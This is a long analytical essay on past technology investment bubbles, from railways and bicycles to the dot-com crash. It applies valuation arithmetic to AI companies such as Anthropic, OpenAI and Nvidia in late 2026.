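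Greenwood and colleagues also asked whether anyone could have told the two groups apart in advance. Industries heading for a crash had become more volatile over the previous year, and their younger companies had risen fastest. More of their companies had recently issued new shares (34%, against 22% in the industries that did not crash). Their share prices had risen at an accelerating pace, and the stock market as a whole was more expensive. Neither heavy trading nor sales growth distinguished the two groups.

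Several of these signs forecast low returns as well as crashes, which comes close to the "predictable decline" that Fama requires of a bubble. Testing eleven possible signs on 40 cases will turn up some that work by luck, but Greenwood and colleagues report that at least five survive a correction for this. Only rising volatility and fast gains among young companies clearly forecast which American industries would do worse than the market. Results were similar in a second sample of 107 cases from 31 other countries, where about half crashed and the average return again matched the local market.

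### Inventions with and without a bubble

A sample of technologies chosen by share prices leaves out those that never had a boom. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch instead started with 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970 and examined which had set off speculation. Radio had, as had television and the telephone to a lesser degree. Insulin, polyester and the laser had not, although insulin transformed the treatment of diabetic children.

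Goldfarb and Kirsch concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody yet knows how to make money from the invention, or who will.
- Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend on it.
- Many of the people investing are novices.
- A persuasive story leads them all to expect the same thing.

Radio met the first condition because people could see that it was useful but not how it would make money. Department stores ran stations to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast programmes to sell radio sets. An event can also make a story much more compelling. Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, and afterwards 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public.

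According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, novices prefer inventions they can see and use because they mistake familiarity with a product for knowledge of the business. Goldfarb advises, "Be very careful about investing in something that you use", in Smith Brain Trust's *Stop Investing in What You Know* (2019).

Their most useful comparison is between how Cleveland and London financed Charles Brush's electric lighting. In 1879 Brush lit Cleveland's main square with electric arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company, mostly through personal connections, and hardly anyone traded the shares. In London, the public could easily buy shares in companies that used Brush's system, and had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882. That May, the shares of the main Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

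The lamps were the same in both places, so the technology alone cannot explain why only London had a bubble. London's shares were easier to trade, and its investors knew less about the people running the companies. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition of a bubble weakens their evidence about novices. They call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices were investing and a recognisable story was circulating, so the definition partly includes two of the four conditions that are supposed to predict bubbles. They later applied their framework to 30 more recent technologies, which guards against reading too much into the original 58 but does not remove this problem.

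The conditions are also hard to use for investing. In *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, a Maryland Today interview from the book's release in 2019, Goldfarb said that a bubble was forming in machine learning and that Tesla was overvalued. Tesla's share price rose more than tenfold over the next two years. Goldfarb may still have been right about its fundamental value, but anyone who shorted the stock on that advice would have lost heavily.

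### Telephone shares at half price

In 1879 the company that held Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents could get only $50 each for new shares with a face value of $100. It was competing with Western Union, the leading telegraph company, and its patents seemed likely to be challenged in court. Soon afterwards the two companies settled their legal claims and agreed to stay out of each other's business. Within months, investors were paying $600 for the same kind of share, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch.

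The $50 price was fair if a settlement had only a one-in-twelve chance and the shares would have been worthless without one. An investor with good reason to think the odds were better had an advantage. That investor needed to understand patent law and Western Union's intentions, but not how a voice travels along a wire.

Telephone shares stayed volatile. They rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. After the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patents, the price recovered to between $200 and $230. An investor who sold in 1884, thinking the bubble had burst, would have missed this recovery.

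### Railway investors were experienced and still wrong

British railway shares fell 66% between August 1845 and April 1850 (Campbell and Turner, 2012, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*). By the end of November 1845, prices were only 18% below their peak. Shareholders in the Great Western Railway, an established line, earned 82% in the two years to February 1845, including dividends. Anyone who bought in February 1845 and held for three years lost 39%. Those who held the shares for all five years still gained 10%.

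Campbell and Turner used lists printed by Parliament to find out who had promised money to new railways. Merchants supplied 31% of the capital, and gentlemen, nobles and military officers supplied 34%. Victorian satirists had portrayed the investors as naive and often penniless, and later writers added widows and clergymen, but women and clergymen supplied 1.2% of the capital and working-class investors about 0.1%. Many of the investors had invested before. In Scotland, where a list of bank shareholders survives, people who already owned bank shares supplied at least 44% of the money.

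Campbell and Turner's figures probably understate the role of small investors. The list from the height of the boom left out anyone who promised less than £2,000, a large sum at the time. Subscribers could also sell once trading began, often at an immediate profit, and the lists do not show who bought from them.

The Great Western's own records do include later buyers, and show a broadly similar mix of people, though with more women. Campbell and Turner classed investors as losers if they bought after February 1843 and still held the shares in February 1848. Allowing for other differences, women had a 51% chance of being losers and men a 42% chance. Merchants and people who lived near the line were more likely to have bought early and sold in time.

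Experience therefore helped some investors avoid losses, but investors as a whole still misjudged railways. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that reliable figures available at the time showed there would be too little demand for the planned lines. The investors included Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. If Odlyzko is right, they made an investor error in the strict sense, because they could have known better. The error was commercial, since the trains worked as well as the engineers had promised.

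Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, judges railway investors less harshly than Odlyzko does. Share prices correctly anticipated short-term changes in dividends but not later ones, and Campbell considers the investors short-sighted rather than irrational. This is compatible with much of Odlyzko's account. Most of a new railway's value lay in future traffic on an unbuilt line, so an investor could be right about next year's dividend and badly wrong about what the share was worth. The two disagree about whether investors could have foreseen the later disappointment. Odlyzko's evidence is more directly relevant to that question because it concerns information people could have looked up at the time.

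Another possible defence of the investors is the learning model, in which a technology's risk becomes systematic as its use spreads. Campbell and Turner (2010), in ‘The Greatest Bubble in History’, found little evidence that this model explains railway prices.

Industry insiders invested heavily too. Directors of existing railways supplied 15% of the capital for new ones, and the lines they chose did better than average. Members of the committees that promoted new railways supplied almost a fifth of the money for their own schemes, but in the long run the lines they invested in did worse than others. Some may have wanted a railway near their home or business regardless of what it earned. But many probably believed what they were telling other investors, since people who meant only to cheat the public would hardly have risked so much of their own money.

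### Bicycle insiders sold to gentlemen

Air-filled tyres and better frames greatly improved bicycles in the late nineteenth century, and British factories were soon making about 750,000 a year. *Riding the Bubble or Taken for a Ride?* (Quinn and Turner, 2021) tracks an index of bicycle companies' shares that rose from 88 in January 1896 to 250 in May. The index was still 241 in March 1897, but by January 1899 it had fallen to 66, a loss of 73% in under two years. *Technological revolutions and speculative finance* (Quinn, 2019) concludes that neither the companies' fundamentals nor changes in risk fully explain these movements.

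During the bicycle boom of the 1890s, new companies rushed to sell shares, as in many of the American booms that ended in a crash. Newspapers listed share prices for 18 bicycle, tube and tyre companies in January 1896 and 123 in August 1897.

Companies had to publish their shareholders' names, addresses and occupations every year. Quinn and Turner collected 12,167 of these entries from 25 companies, covering one date before prices collapsed and another during the fall. Between the two dates, the average share price dropped from 109% of face value to 37%.

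| Shareholders | Share of capital before the crash | Share of capital during the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| Directors and others who worked in the bicycle industry | 33.7% | 25.3% |
| Gentlemen | 16.0% | 27.7% |

The people who knew most about bicycles sold their shares, while gentlemen, who lived on private incomes, bought. Gentlemen who lived near a stock exchange lost the most, and they went from under 2% of all shareholders to over 8%. They had money, free time and easy access to trading, and they were not especially ignorant. Clergymen, whom people at the time considered the least experienced investors, held only 0.2% of the capital in bicycle companies before the crash, compared with 1.7% in the stock market as a whole.

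Quinn and Turner interpret the insiders' sales as evidence that they knowingly held overpriced shares and sold before the bubble burst, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. There is a more innocent explanation for some of the selling, which is that founders often keep a large block of shares when a company lists and sell part of it later, whatever they think of the price.

The dates of the sales are also inconclusive. Investors of all kinds sold unusually often in March 1897, when prices peaked a second time, but many people sell in a month of great excitement. Quinn and Turner suggest that a magazine article advising readers to sell may have coordinated these sales. The article appeared on 27 March, more than two weeks after the peak, so it cannot have caused the first part of the fall in prices.

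Outsiders who bet against bicycle shares because they thought them too expensive took a serious risk. Quinn (2019), in *Squeezing the bears*, describes three corners in 1896 and 1897, in which buyers gained control of so many of a company's shares that short sellers could not easily get the ones they owed. Short sellers lost heavily in two of the three.

### Radio and the crash of 1929

An RCA share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that, even allowing for dividends, the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s. By then the company made most of its money from television.

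RCA's shares collapsed along with almost every other share, so their fall does not by itself show that investors had misjudged radio. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 89% between September 1929 and July 1932. A dollar invested in RCA at the peak shrank to about 3 cents, compared with about 11 cents for the index.

Greenwood and colleagues' cases allow a comparison between this crash and the one in 2000. The table shows what happened to industries in the two years after they qualified as booming.

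| Industry | Date it qualified | Two-year return | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks | March 1928 | −22% | −58 points |
| Chemicals | January 1929 | −47% | −15 points |
| Electrical equipment | January 1929 | −41% | −8 points |
| Utilities | July 1929 | −45% | +4 points |
| Computer hardware | March 1999 | −32% | −25 points |
| Software | March 1999 | −36% | −29 points |
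| Electronic equipment | December 1999 | −56% | −37 points |
| Measuring and control equipment | February 2000 | −65% | −27 points |

Apart from cars, the booming industries of the 1920s did not do much worse than the market, and utilities did slightly better. Technology shares did far worse than the market after 1999, so the dot-com crash is much better evidence that investors had overpriced a particular technology rather than shares in general.

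Research on patents also suggests that investors in the 1920s judged technology fairly well. *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (Nicholas, 2008) compared the market values of American companies between 1910 and 1939 with the quality of their patents, measured by how often later patents cited them. Investors valued good patents much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s. The crash did not significantly reduce the value they placed on patents relative to factories and equipment.

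Goldfarb and Kirsch describe the 1920s as the most dramatic example of a rising market drawing in new investors. If they are right, investors in a market full of newcomers could still distinguish companies with important inventions from those without, though prices overall may have been too high.

### How long dot-com buyers waited

The Nasdaq Composite closed at 1,005 on 9 August 1995, the day the web browser company Netscape listed. From its peak in March 2000 to its low in October 2002, the index fell 78%. Someone who bought the index on the day Netscape listed was still about 11% ahead at that low. Someone who bought at the peak had to wait until April 2015 for the index to recover, and until January 2018 after allowing for inflation. Dividends would have shortened the wait slightly.

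Shares in internet companies moved even faster. An index of 400 of them rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months. Even after that fall, they cost twice as much as they had three years earlier.

Some buyers overlooked how much the online toy shop eToys would have to sell to justify its share price. At $86 a share, eToys had a market value of $7.7 billion, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. If it had kept 5 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, like an ordinary retailer, and investors had valued it at 20 times its annual profit, it would have needed annual sales of $7.7 billion to justify that price. Its sales in 1999 were $30 million, about 1/250 of that. The shares fell to 9 cents, and the company closed in March 2001.

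Judging a business like eToys takes some knowledge of retailing but very little of the internet. Toby Lenk, who ran the company, had no background in retailing. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that nobody had experience building an internet business either.

Many of the people supplying the money were also new to investing. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000. Customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times more likely to buy shares with borrowed money than customers of Merrill Lynch, a traditional broker. But large institutions and hedge funds also bought technology shares during the boom, so newcomers were not solely responsible for the prices.

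The crash may have pushed some prices too low. Amazon's shares traded at over $100 in December 1999 and at about $6 in the autumn of 2001. They passed $100 again in 2009, so shares bought at the low were worth more than 16 times their purchase price about eight years later. The low price may have been reasonable, since Amazon was losing money and might have gone bankrupt, as eToys did. Still, investors who understood retailing well enough to tell the two companies apart had an opportunity that most people missed.

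### Expertise and losses

Share prices fell by similar amounts after booms that attracted different kinds of buyers. Railway shares fell 66% and bicycle shares 73%, and the buyers in both booms were mainly people with experience of business or investing. Dot-com shares attracted more newcomers, and the Nasdaq fell 78%. Prices can therefore collapse even when most buyers are experienced. Three cases are too few to show that novices make no difference, especially as the falls took different lengths of time and happened in different economies.

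Expertise helped determine who bore the losses. In railways, merchants did better than less experienced investors, and in the bicycle boom, insiders sold many of their shares to people outside the industry. Knowledgeable investors can protect themselves without correcting the price, because selling at the top passes the loss to the buyer.

Bicycle insiders may have done better than many railway promoters because their forecasts were easier. A bicycle company's staff could see orders weakening months before the accounts showed it, while a railway promoter had to predict traffic years ahead on a line that did not exist. People who work at AI companies can also see current orders, but most of their companies' value depends on profits many years away. They may know little more about those profits than railway promoters knew about future traffic.

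## Why a successful technology can be a poor investment

An investor can be right that a technology will change the world and still lose money on the companies that develop it. Shareholders receive only the profit their company keeps, and much of a technology's value may go to other people. Competition passes that value to customers through lower prices. Skilled staff can demand higher pay, suppliers can charge more for scarce parts, and a company founded ten years later may take the whole market.

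Suppose a technology will save its users $1 trillion a year forever, and investors require a return of 10%. Its developers are together worth $1 trillion if they keep a tenth of the saving as profit, but only $200 billion if they keep a fiftieth. An investor who forecast the saving correctly but paid a price that assumed the developers would keep a tenth would lose 80% if they kept a fiftieth.

### How much do innovators keep?

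*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the social value of innovation between 1948 and 2001, as profits above an ordinary return on capital. Social value is what an innovation is worth to everyone, whether through profits or cheaper goods.

When businesses learn to make the same goods with fewer resources, their costs fall. They pass some or all of the saving to customers through lower prices and keep any remainder as extra profit. Nordhaus estimated from data on American businesses outside farming that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at first, and that competition then reduced their profit by about 20% a year.

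The constant-growth formula shows roughly how those two figures produce such a small share. Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year forever, and the innovator's profit starts at $7 and falls 20% a year. At a discount rate of 9%, the profits are worth 7/(0.09 + 0.20), or $24, and the savings are worth 100/0.09, or $1,111. The innovator's share is therefore 2.2%. The low starting point matters more than the erosion, since an innovator who started with the full $100 and lost 20% a year would still keep 31%.

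Nordhaus called a 2005 version of the paper *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold expects to get rich, but once other people learn the trick, gold will cost little more than lead.

The 2.2% is an average over the whole economy, including improvements that nobody could patent or sell, such as better ways to run a warehouse. It is therefore a poor guide to a company with strong legal protection or no close competitor. It also leaves out what inventors and other staff gained in higher pay. Official productivity figures miss much of the value of entirely new products, which suggests the true share could be even lower.

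The 2.2% figure is the innovator's share of the value created, not a rate of return. An innovator who spent $5 to earn profits worth $24 earned a high return, even though customers gained far more. Investors lose money only if they pay for a larger share of the value than the company will keep.

### A few companies produce nearly all the gains

Shareholders' gains are also very unevenly spread. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, Bessembinder (2018) measured how much wealth about 25,300 American companies created for their shareholders from 1926 to 2016, beyond what the same money would have earned in short-term government debt. The total was nearly $35 trillion. Ninety companies produced over half of it, and 1,092 companies, about 4%, produced all of it. The other 96% together only matched government debt, because some companies' gains offset others' losses. More than half of all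 shares lost money over their time on the stock market, and the most common result was a loss of 100%.

The gains have since become more concentrated. The number of companies that accounted for half of them fell to 72 by 2022, according to CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research*, and to 46 by 2025, according to *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026). By then, total gains had reached $91 trillion. The average share had returned over 30,000%, but the median share had lost 6.9%.

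Chance alone can leave most buyers with a loss even when the average return is zero or positive. After two years, a share that is equally likely to rise or fall by 20% each year has a one-in-four chance of being up 44%, a one-in-two chance of being down 4% and a one-in-four chance of being down 36%. The average result is zero, but three buyers in four lose money. Bessembinder simulated volatile shares with an average return of 0.5% a month. Over ten years the expected gain was 82%, but the median result was a loss of 85%.

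A new industry can be even more lopsided. For example, twenty companies, each worth $10 billion, might compete to sell a technology that everyone knows will succeed. Ten years later, one might be worth $300 billion and the rest nothing. Together they would have gained 50%, but an investor's return would depend on how many of them he or she bought.

| Companies bought, in equal amounts | Chance of owning the winner | Return with the winner | Return without it |
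|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | +2,900% | −100% |
| 5 | 25% | +500% | −100% |
| 10 | 50% | +200% | −100% |
| 20 | 100% | +50% | – |

If each investor picks one company at random, 95% of them lose everything. Their confidence in the technology is justified, but it gives them no advantage because everyone shares it. A specialist who could rule out ten of the companies would be certain to triple their money. But such specialists are hard to identify. In Morrow (2026), *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, Bessembinder warns that spotting great companies in advance is very different from spotting them in hindsight.

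Buying all twenty companies is safe only if the winner is among them and keeps enough of the value. If competition limits the winner's value to $150 billion, an investor who owns all twenty loses 25%. If the winner is a company that has not yet listed, that investor loses everything.

### When the winners are not yet on the market

Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that a major new technology can reduce the value of the stock market before it raises it. Large, established companies are good at making small improvements to what they already do. Their shares fall when investors realise that their methods will become obsolete and that their managers and staff will resist new ones. Small private companies develop the technology, but they add nothing to the stock market's value until they list or a listed company buys them.

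Greenwood and Jovanovic use this to explain the American stock market of the 1970s. According to *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000), the market's value fell from 113% of the country's yearly output in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed near that level for ten years. Microsoft did not list until 1986. By 1996 the market was worth 132% of output, and companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise since 1981.

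That fraction exaggerates what the older companies' shareholders missed, because a private company's listing raises the market's total value even if nobody becomes richer that day. Still, someone who foresaw the computer age in 1970 could not have bought shares in many of the companies that would gain most from it.

The more familiar explanation for the fall in 1973 and 1974 is that oil prices soared. Jovanovic replies that more expensive oil should have hurt current profits more than distant ones, so share prices should have fallen less than profits. He adds that industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others. Shares fell most in industries that relied heavily on information technology. But high inflation could also have made investors demand higher returns. Hobijn and Jovanovic acknowledge that the argument also assumes investors saw the revolution coming by early 1973. Affordable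 personal computers did not yet exist then.

New companies that list during a boom can still reward investors. Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau found that the companies that listed in the 1920s, many of them selling products for newly electrified homes and factories, were worth nearly $1.5 trillion in 1998. The companies that listed in the 1970s were worth only slightly more, although investors had put nearly four times as much money into the market in the 1970s. In 2000, Jovanovic predicted that the surviving internet companies would more than make up for the failures.

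Of the five companies that have added most to shareholders' wealth since 1926, two listed during the internet boom, Amazon in 1997 and Nvidia in 1999. Apple and Microsoft had listed in the 1980s, and Google, now Alphabet, listed in 2004, after the crash.

### Who gains when AI gets cheaper?

Customers have gained a great deal from competition between AI developers. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

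The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for being first, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

AI developers' profits don't have to fall when prices do, because their costs fall too, but they must sell many more answers to make up for the smaller profit on each one. Suppose an answer sells for $1 and costs 60 cents to produce, and a year later the price has fallen 13-fold, to 7.7 cents. If the cost has also fallen 13-fold, the profit on each answer has dropped from 40 cents to about 3 cents, and the developer must sell 13 times as many answers to earn as much as before. If the cost has fallen only tenfold, it must sell about 24 times as many.

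Test scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work, as Roodman and Bye admit. Customers also tend to switch to better models, which can cost more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rose. A developer can therefore keep its prices up by improving its models, but it has to keep paying for the improvements.

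Open-weight models make it harder for developers to profit from their older models. Developers of open-weight models publish them so that anyone with suitable computers can run them without paying the developer for each answer. The best open-weight models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Tabarrok considers this less of a threat than it seems, because the leading developers' models are also getting cheaper to run (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). Lower running costs help those developers keep their customers, but they may not make much money if they match a free competitor's price.

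### What suppliers and staff take

Chipmakers have kept far more of their revenue than AI developers have. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8%, while Sacra estimates OpenAI's at 33%. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

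These chips also remain useful for the most advanced work for only about three years, according to an estimate cited in *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025). Railway companies could wait decades for traffic to grow, but an AI developer that buys chips before it has enough customers may have to replace them by the time the customers arrive.

Nvidia's investors cannot count on such margins lasting either, because high profits attract competitors. Google designs a rival type of AI chip called the TPU, and Epoch AI reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs between the second and third quarters of 2026.

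Staff may also take a growing share. Anthropic brings in about $14 million of revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A researcher who could take valuable knowledge to a competitor is well placed to negotiate higher pay.

### How leading laboratories could keep more

The cost of competing may protect the largest developers. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, by Epoch AI's estimate, and few companies can raise that much. If only two or three could afford to build the best models, they might not need to cut prices as much. But much of the spending that keeps smaller competitors out goes to suppliers, and companies as rich as Google and Meta can afford to keep competing.

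A developer could also keep its best model private so that competitors could not train their own models on its answers. The developer could use the model to design drugs or write software and sell the results, earning money from the value of that work rather than the market price of an answer. But it would have to succeed in the drug or software business, where it may have no experience.

Automated research could matter most, because if a laboratory's AI improves the next AI, an early lead might grow instead of shrinking. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead and its AI makes its research 50% faster. It will do three years' work in the next two years, and if its competitor's research does not speed up, its lead will grow to 18 months' worth of work. If the competitor has equally good AI, however, it will need only four months to cover the original six-month gap, so automation would make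 the lead worth less. Epoch AI said in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research.

Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, suggested to Thornhill that a company that built an AI exceeding the sum of human knowledge would be worth more than any other company in history. That could be right if the company had no competitor for several years. If three companies built such an AI within months of each other, customers might get most of the benefit, even though the technology would be just as impressive.

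### Why technical experts can make this mistake

An investor trying to avoid this mistake mainly needs commercial knowledge. The important questions are how much extra customers will pay for the best model, how easily they can switch to another and how much suppliers can charge. Someone who has watched prices collapse in another industry, such as solar panels or memory chips, may answer these questions better than someone who has trained a large model. Technical experts may even be more likely to make the mistake, because they see most clearly how valuable the technology will be and can easily assume that the companies that make it will be equally valuable.

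Some technical people recognize that a successful technology can be a poor investment. Thornhill reports that Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, expects AI to transform the economy and also expects that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money". In the Washington Examiner's *The next bubble to pop* (2026), Henry Miller and Andrew Fillat, a co-inventor of relational databases who later worked in venture capital, argue that AI may be enormously valuable to society and still disappoint investors. They expect many customers to find that an older, cheaper model is good enough.

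Technical knowledge still helps with part of the problem. An engineer can judge how quickly competitors could copy a model, or whether a cheap model can do a particular job. In 2016, someone who knew that researchers trained neural networks on Nvidia's chips had a good reason to buy its shares. Nvidia then produced 9.3% of the American stock market's net gains from 2017 to 2025. An investor who assumed that competition always passes the profits on to customers would have missed this opportunity.

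## What AI company prices assumed in late 2026

Even when a technology succeeds, shareholders' returns depend on the price they paid for their shares. Anyone can work backwards from that price to the revenue and profit that would justify it. The calculation depends on a few inputs, and people who disagree about a price often disagree about only one of them.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in November

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, above the range it had proposed. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others may receive later, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than the record $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Extra shares sold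 later took the total to about $94 billion.

Anthropic's shares opened the next day at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at $97.17 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about AI, Stan reported.

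OpenAI, which was raising money privately, lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion in October as AI shares fell, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Young (2026) in *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*. It also cut the amount it wanted to raise from about $30 billion to at most $20 billion, which CNBC confirmed, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). By 7 November it had raised $11 billion at the lower valuation, as Ehsan reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That was still 47% above its March valuation.

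### Why Anthropic reported a loss of $104 billion

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). About $94 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, mostly on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. If investors lend a company $10 billion through such notes and the shares they can claim rise in value to $30 billion, the company records a $20 billion loss, although no money has left it.

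The lenders will own part of the company, so other shareholders will own a smaller percentage of it. But a valuation that counts all future shares should already include the lenders' stake, so also subtracting the $94 billion from Anthropic's value would count that stake twice.

The operating result excludes this charge and shows much more about the business. The figures below come from the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The adjusted margin excludes share-based staff pay and non-cash donations.

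| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss included $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Computing also cost more, because the company had to rent much of it on expensive short contracts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and points out that its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. That figure leaves out pay in shares, which uses no cash but reduces existing shareholders' stakes.

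The filing also contains signs of competition. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 5% of second-quarter revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so they can cut back quickly.

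Anthropic can't cut back so easily because it has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. Of that, $70 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments on top of the $895.4 billion.

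Fixed commitments make profits very sensitive to demand. A company with revenue of $500 billion and fixed costs of $350 billion earns $150 billion. If revenue comes in 20% lower, its profit falls by two-thirds. Commitments also benefit shareholders if demand is higher than expected, because a competitor that ordered too little computing will have to turn customers away.

### Nvidia's profits are other companies' spending

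Nvidia already earns the kind of profits that investors in AI developers hope for. Its profit in the quarter to October 2026 was equivalent to $261 billion a year. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) puts the company's value that March at $4.49 trillion. If investors will pay 20 times annual profit in ten years, Nvidia would need to earn about $580 billion a year by then to give someone who bought at the March price a return of 10% a year. That takes profit growth of only 8% a year from the October rate.

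The October rate may not last. If competitors or cautious customers first halved Nvidia's profit, that profit would then need to grow 16% a year to reach the same figure.

Nvidia's sales depend on investment by other companies, especially the large cloud companies. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capital spending at about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. To earn a 10% return on the 2026 spending alone, the companies would have to bring in about $200 billion a year after running costs if what they buy lasts five years, or about $310 billion a year if it lasts three.

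OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $118 billion a year in the autumn. Sales of AI models at that level could not pay for the cloud companies' investment, which therefore depends on growth. The comparison doesn't prove that the cloud companies are overspending, because they also earn money from AI through advertising, office software and other customers.

In the last week of October, several large technology companies reported spending or gave forecasts below analysts' expectations, and AI shares fell sharply that Friday. Lower spending improves a cloud company's cash flow but reduces its suppliers' sales, so the same news can be good for some AI shares and bad for others.

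### Working backwards from $1.25 trillion

Suppose a company is worth V today, pays nothing to shareholders for T years, and investors require a yearly return of r. If investors will then pay k times its annual profit, and it keeps a fraction m of revenue as profit, the revenue it needs is

revenue = V(1 + r)ᵀ/(k × m).

For OpenAI, V is $1.25 trillion. For investors to earn a required return of 12% a year, the company has to be worth about $3.9 trillion in ten years. If investors then pay 25 times profit and OpenAI keeps 30% of revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $520 billion. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion in September, so it would have to grow 26% a year for ten years.

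The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Revenue needed in ten years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $520 billion | 26% |
| Required return of 8% | $360 billion | 22% |
| Required return of 15% | $670 billion | 30% |
| Price of 40 times profit | $320 billion | 21% |
| Price of 15 times profit | $860 billion | 33% |
| Profit margin of 15% | $1,040 billion | 35% |
| 3% more shares every year | $700 billion | 30% |
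| An even chance of ending up worthless | $1,040 billion if it succeeds | 35% |

With a required return of 8% and a price of 40 times profit, the growth rate falls to 16%. With a 15% margin and a price of 15 times profit, it rises to 42%. An analyst can therefore make the same valuation look cautious or absurd without choosing an obviously unreasonable input.

When OpenAI issues new shares, today's investors own a smaller part of the company, so it must become more valuable to give them the same return. OpenAI has been funding its losses partly by selling shares, and like other technology companies it also pays staff in shares. If it borrows instead, it has to repay lenders before shareholders get anything. The starting case leaves out both new shares and debt, so 26% is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate for someone who wants a 12% return.

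Large companies have grown that fast, but rarely. Amazon's sales grew 27% a year from 2010 to 2020, from $34 billion to $386 billion, but its profit in 2020 was only 5.5% of sales. Nvidia's revenue already exceeds $460 billion a year and its margin is 56%, so both the size and the margin are possible. It would be unusual, though, for a company to achieve both while competitors sell something similar and older models keep getting cheaper.

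The calculation can also show that a price is too low. If OpenAI reached revenue of $1 trillion in ten years with a 30% margin and issued no new shares, it would be worth $2.4 trillion today under the starting assumptions, almost twice what investors were paying. Someone with good evidence for that forecast should have considered the November round cheap.

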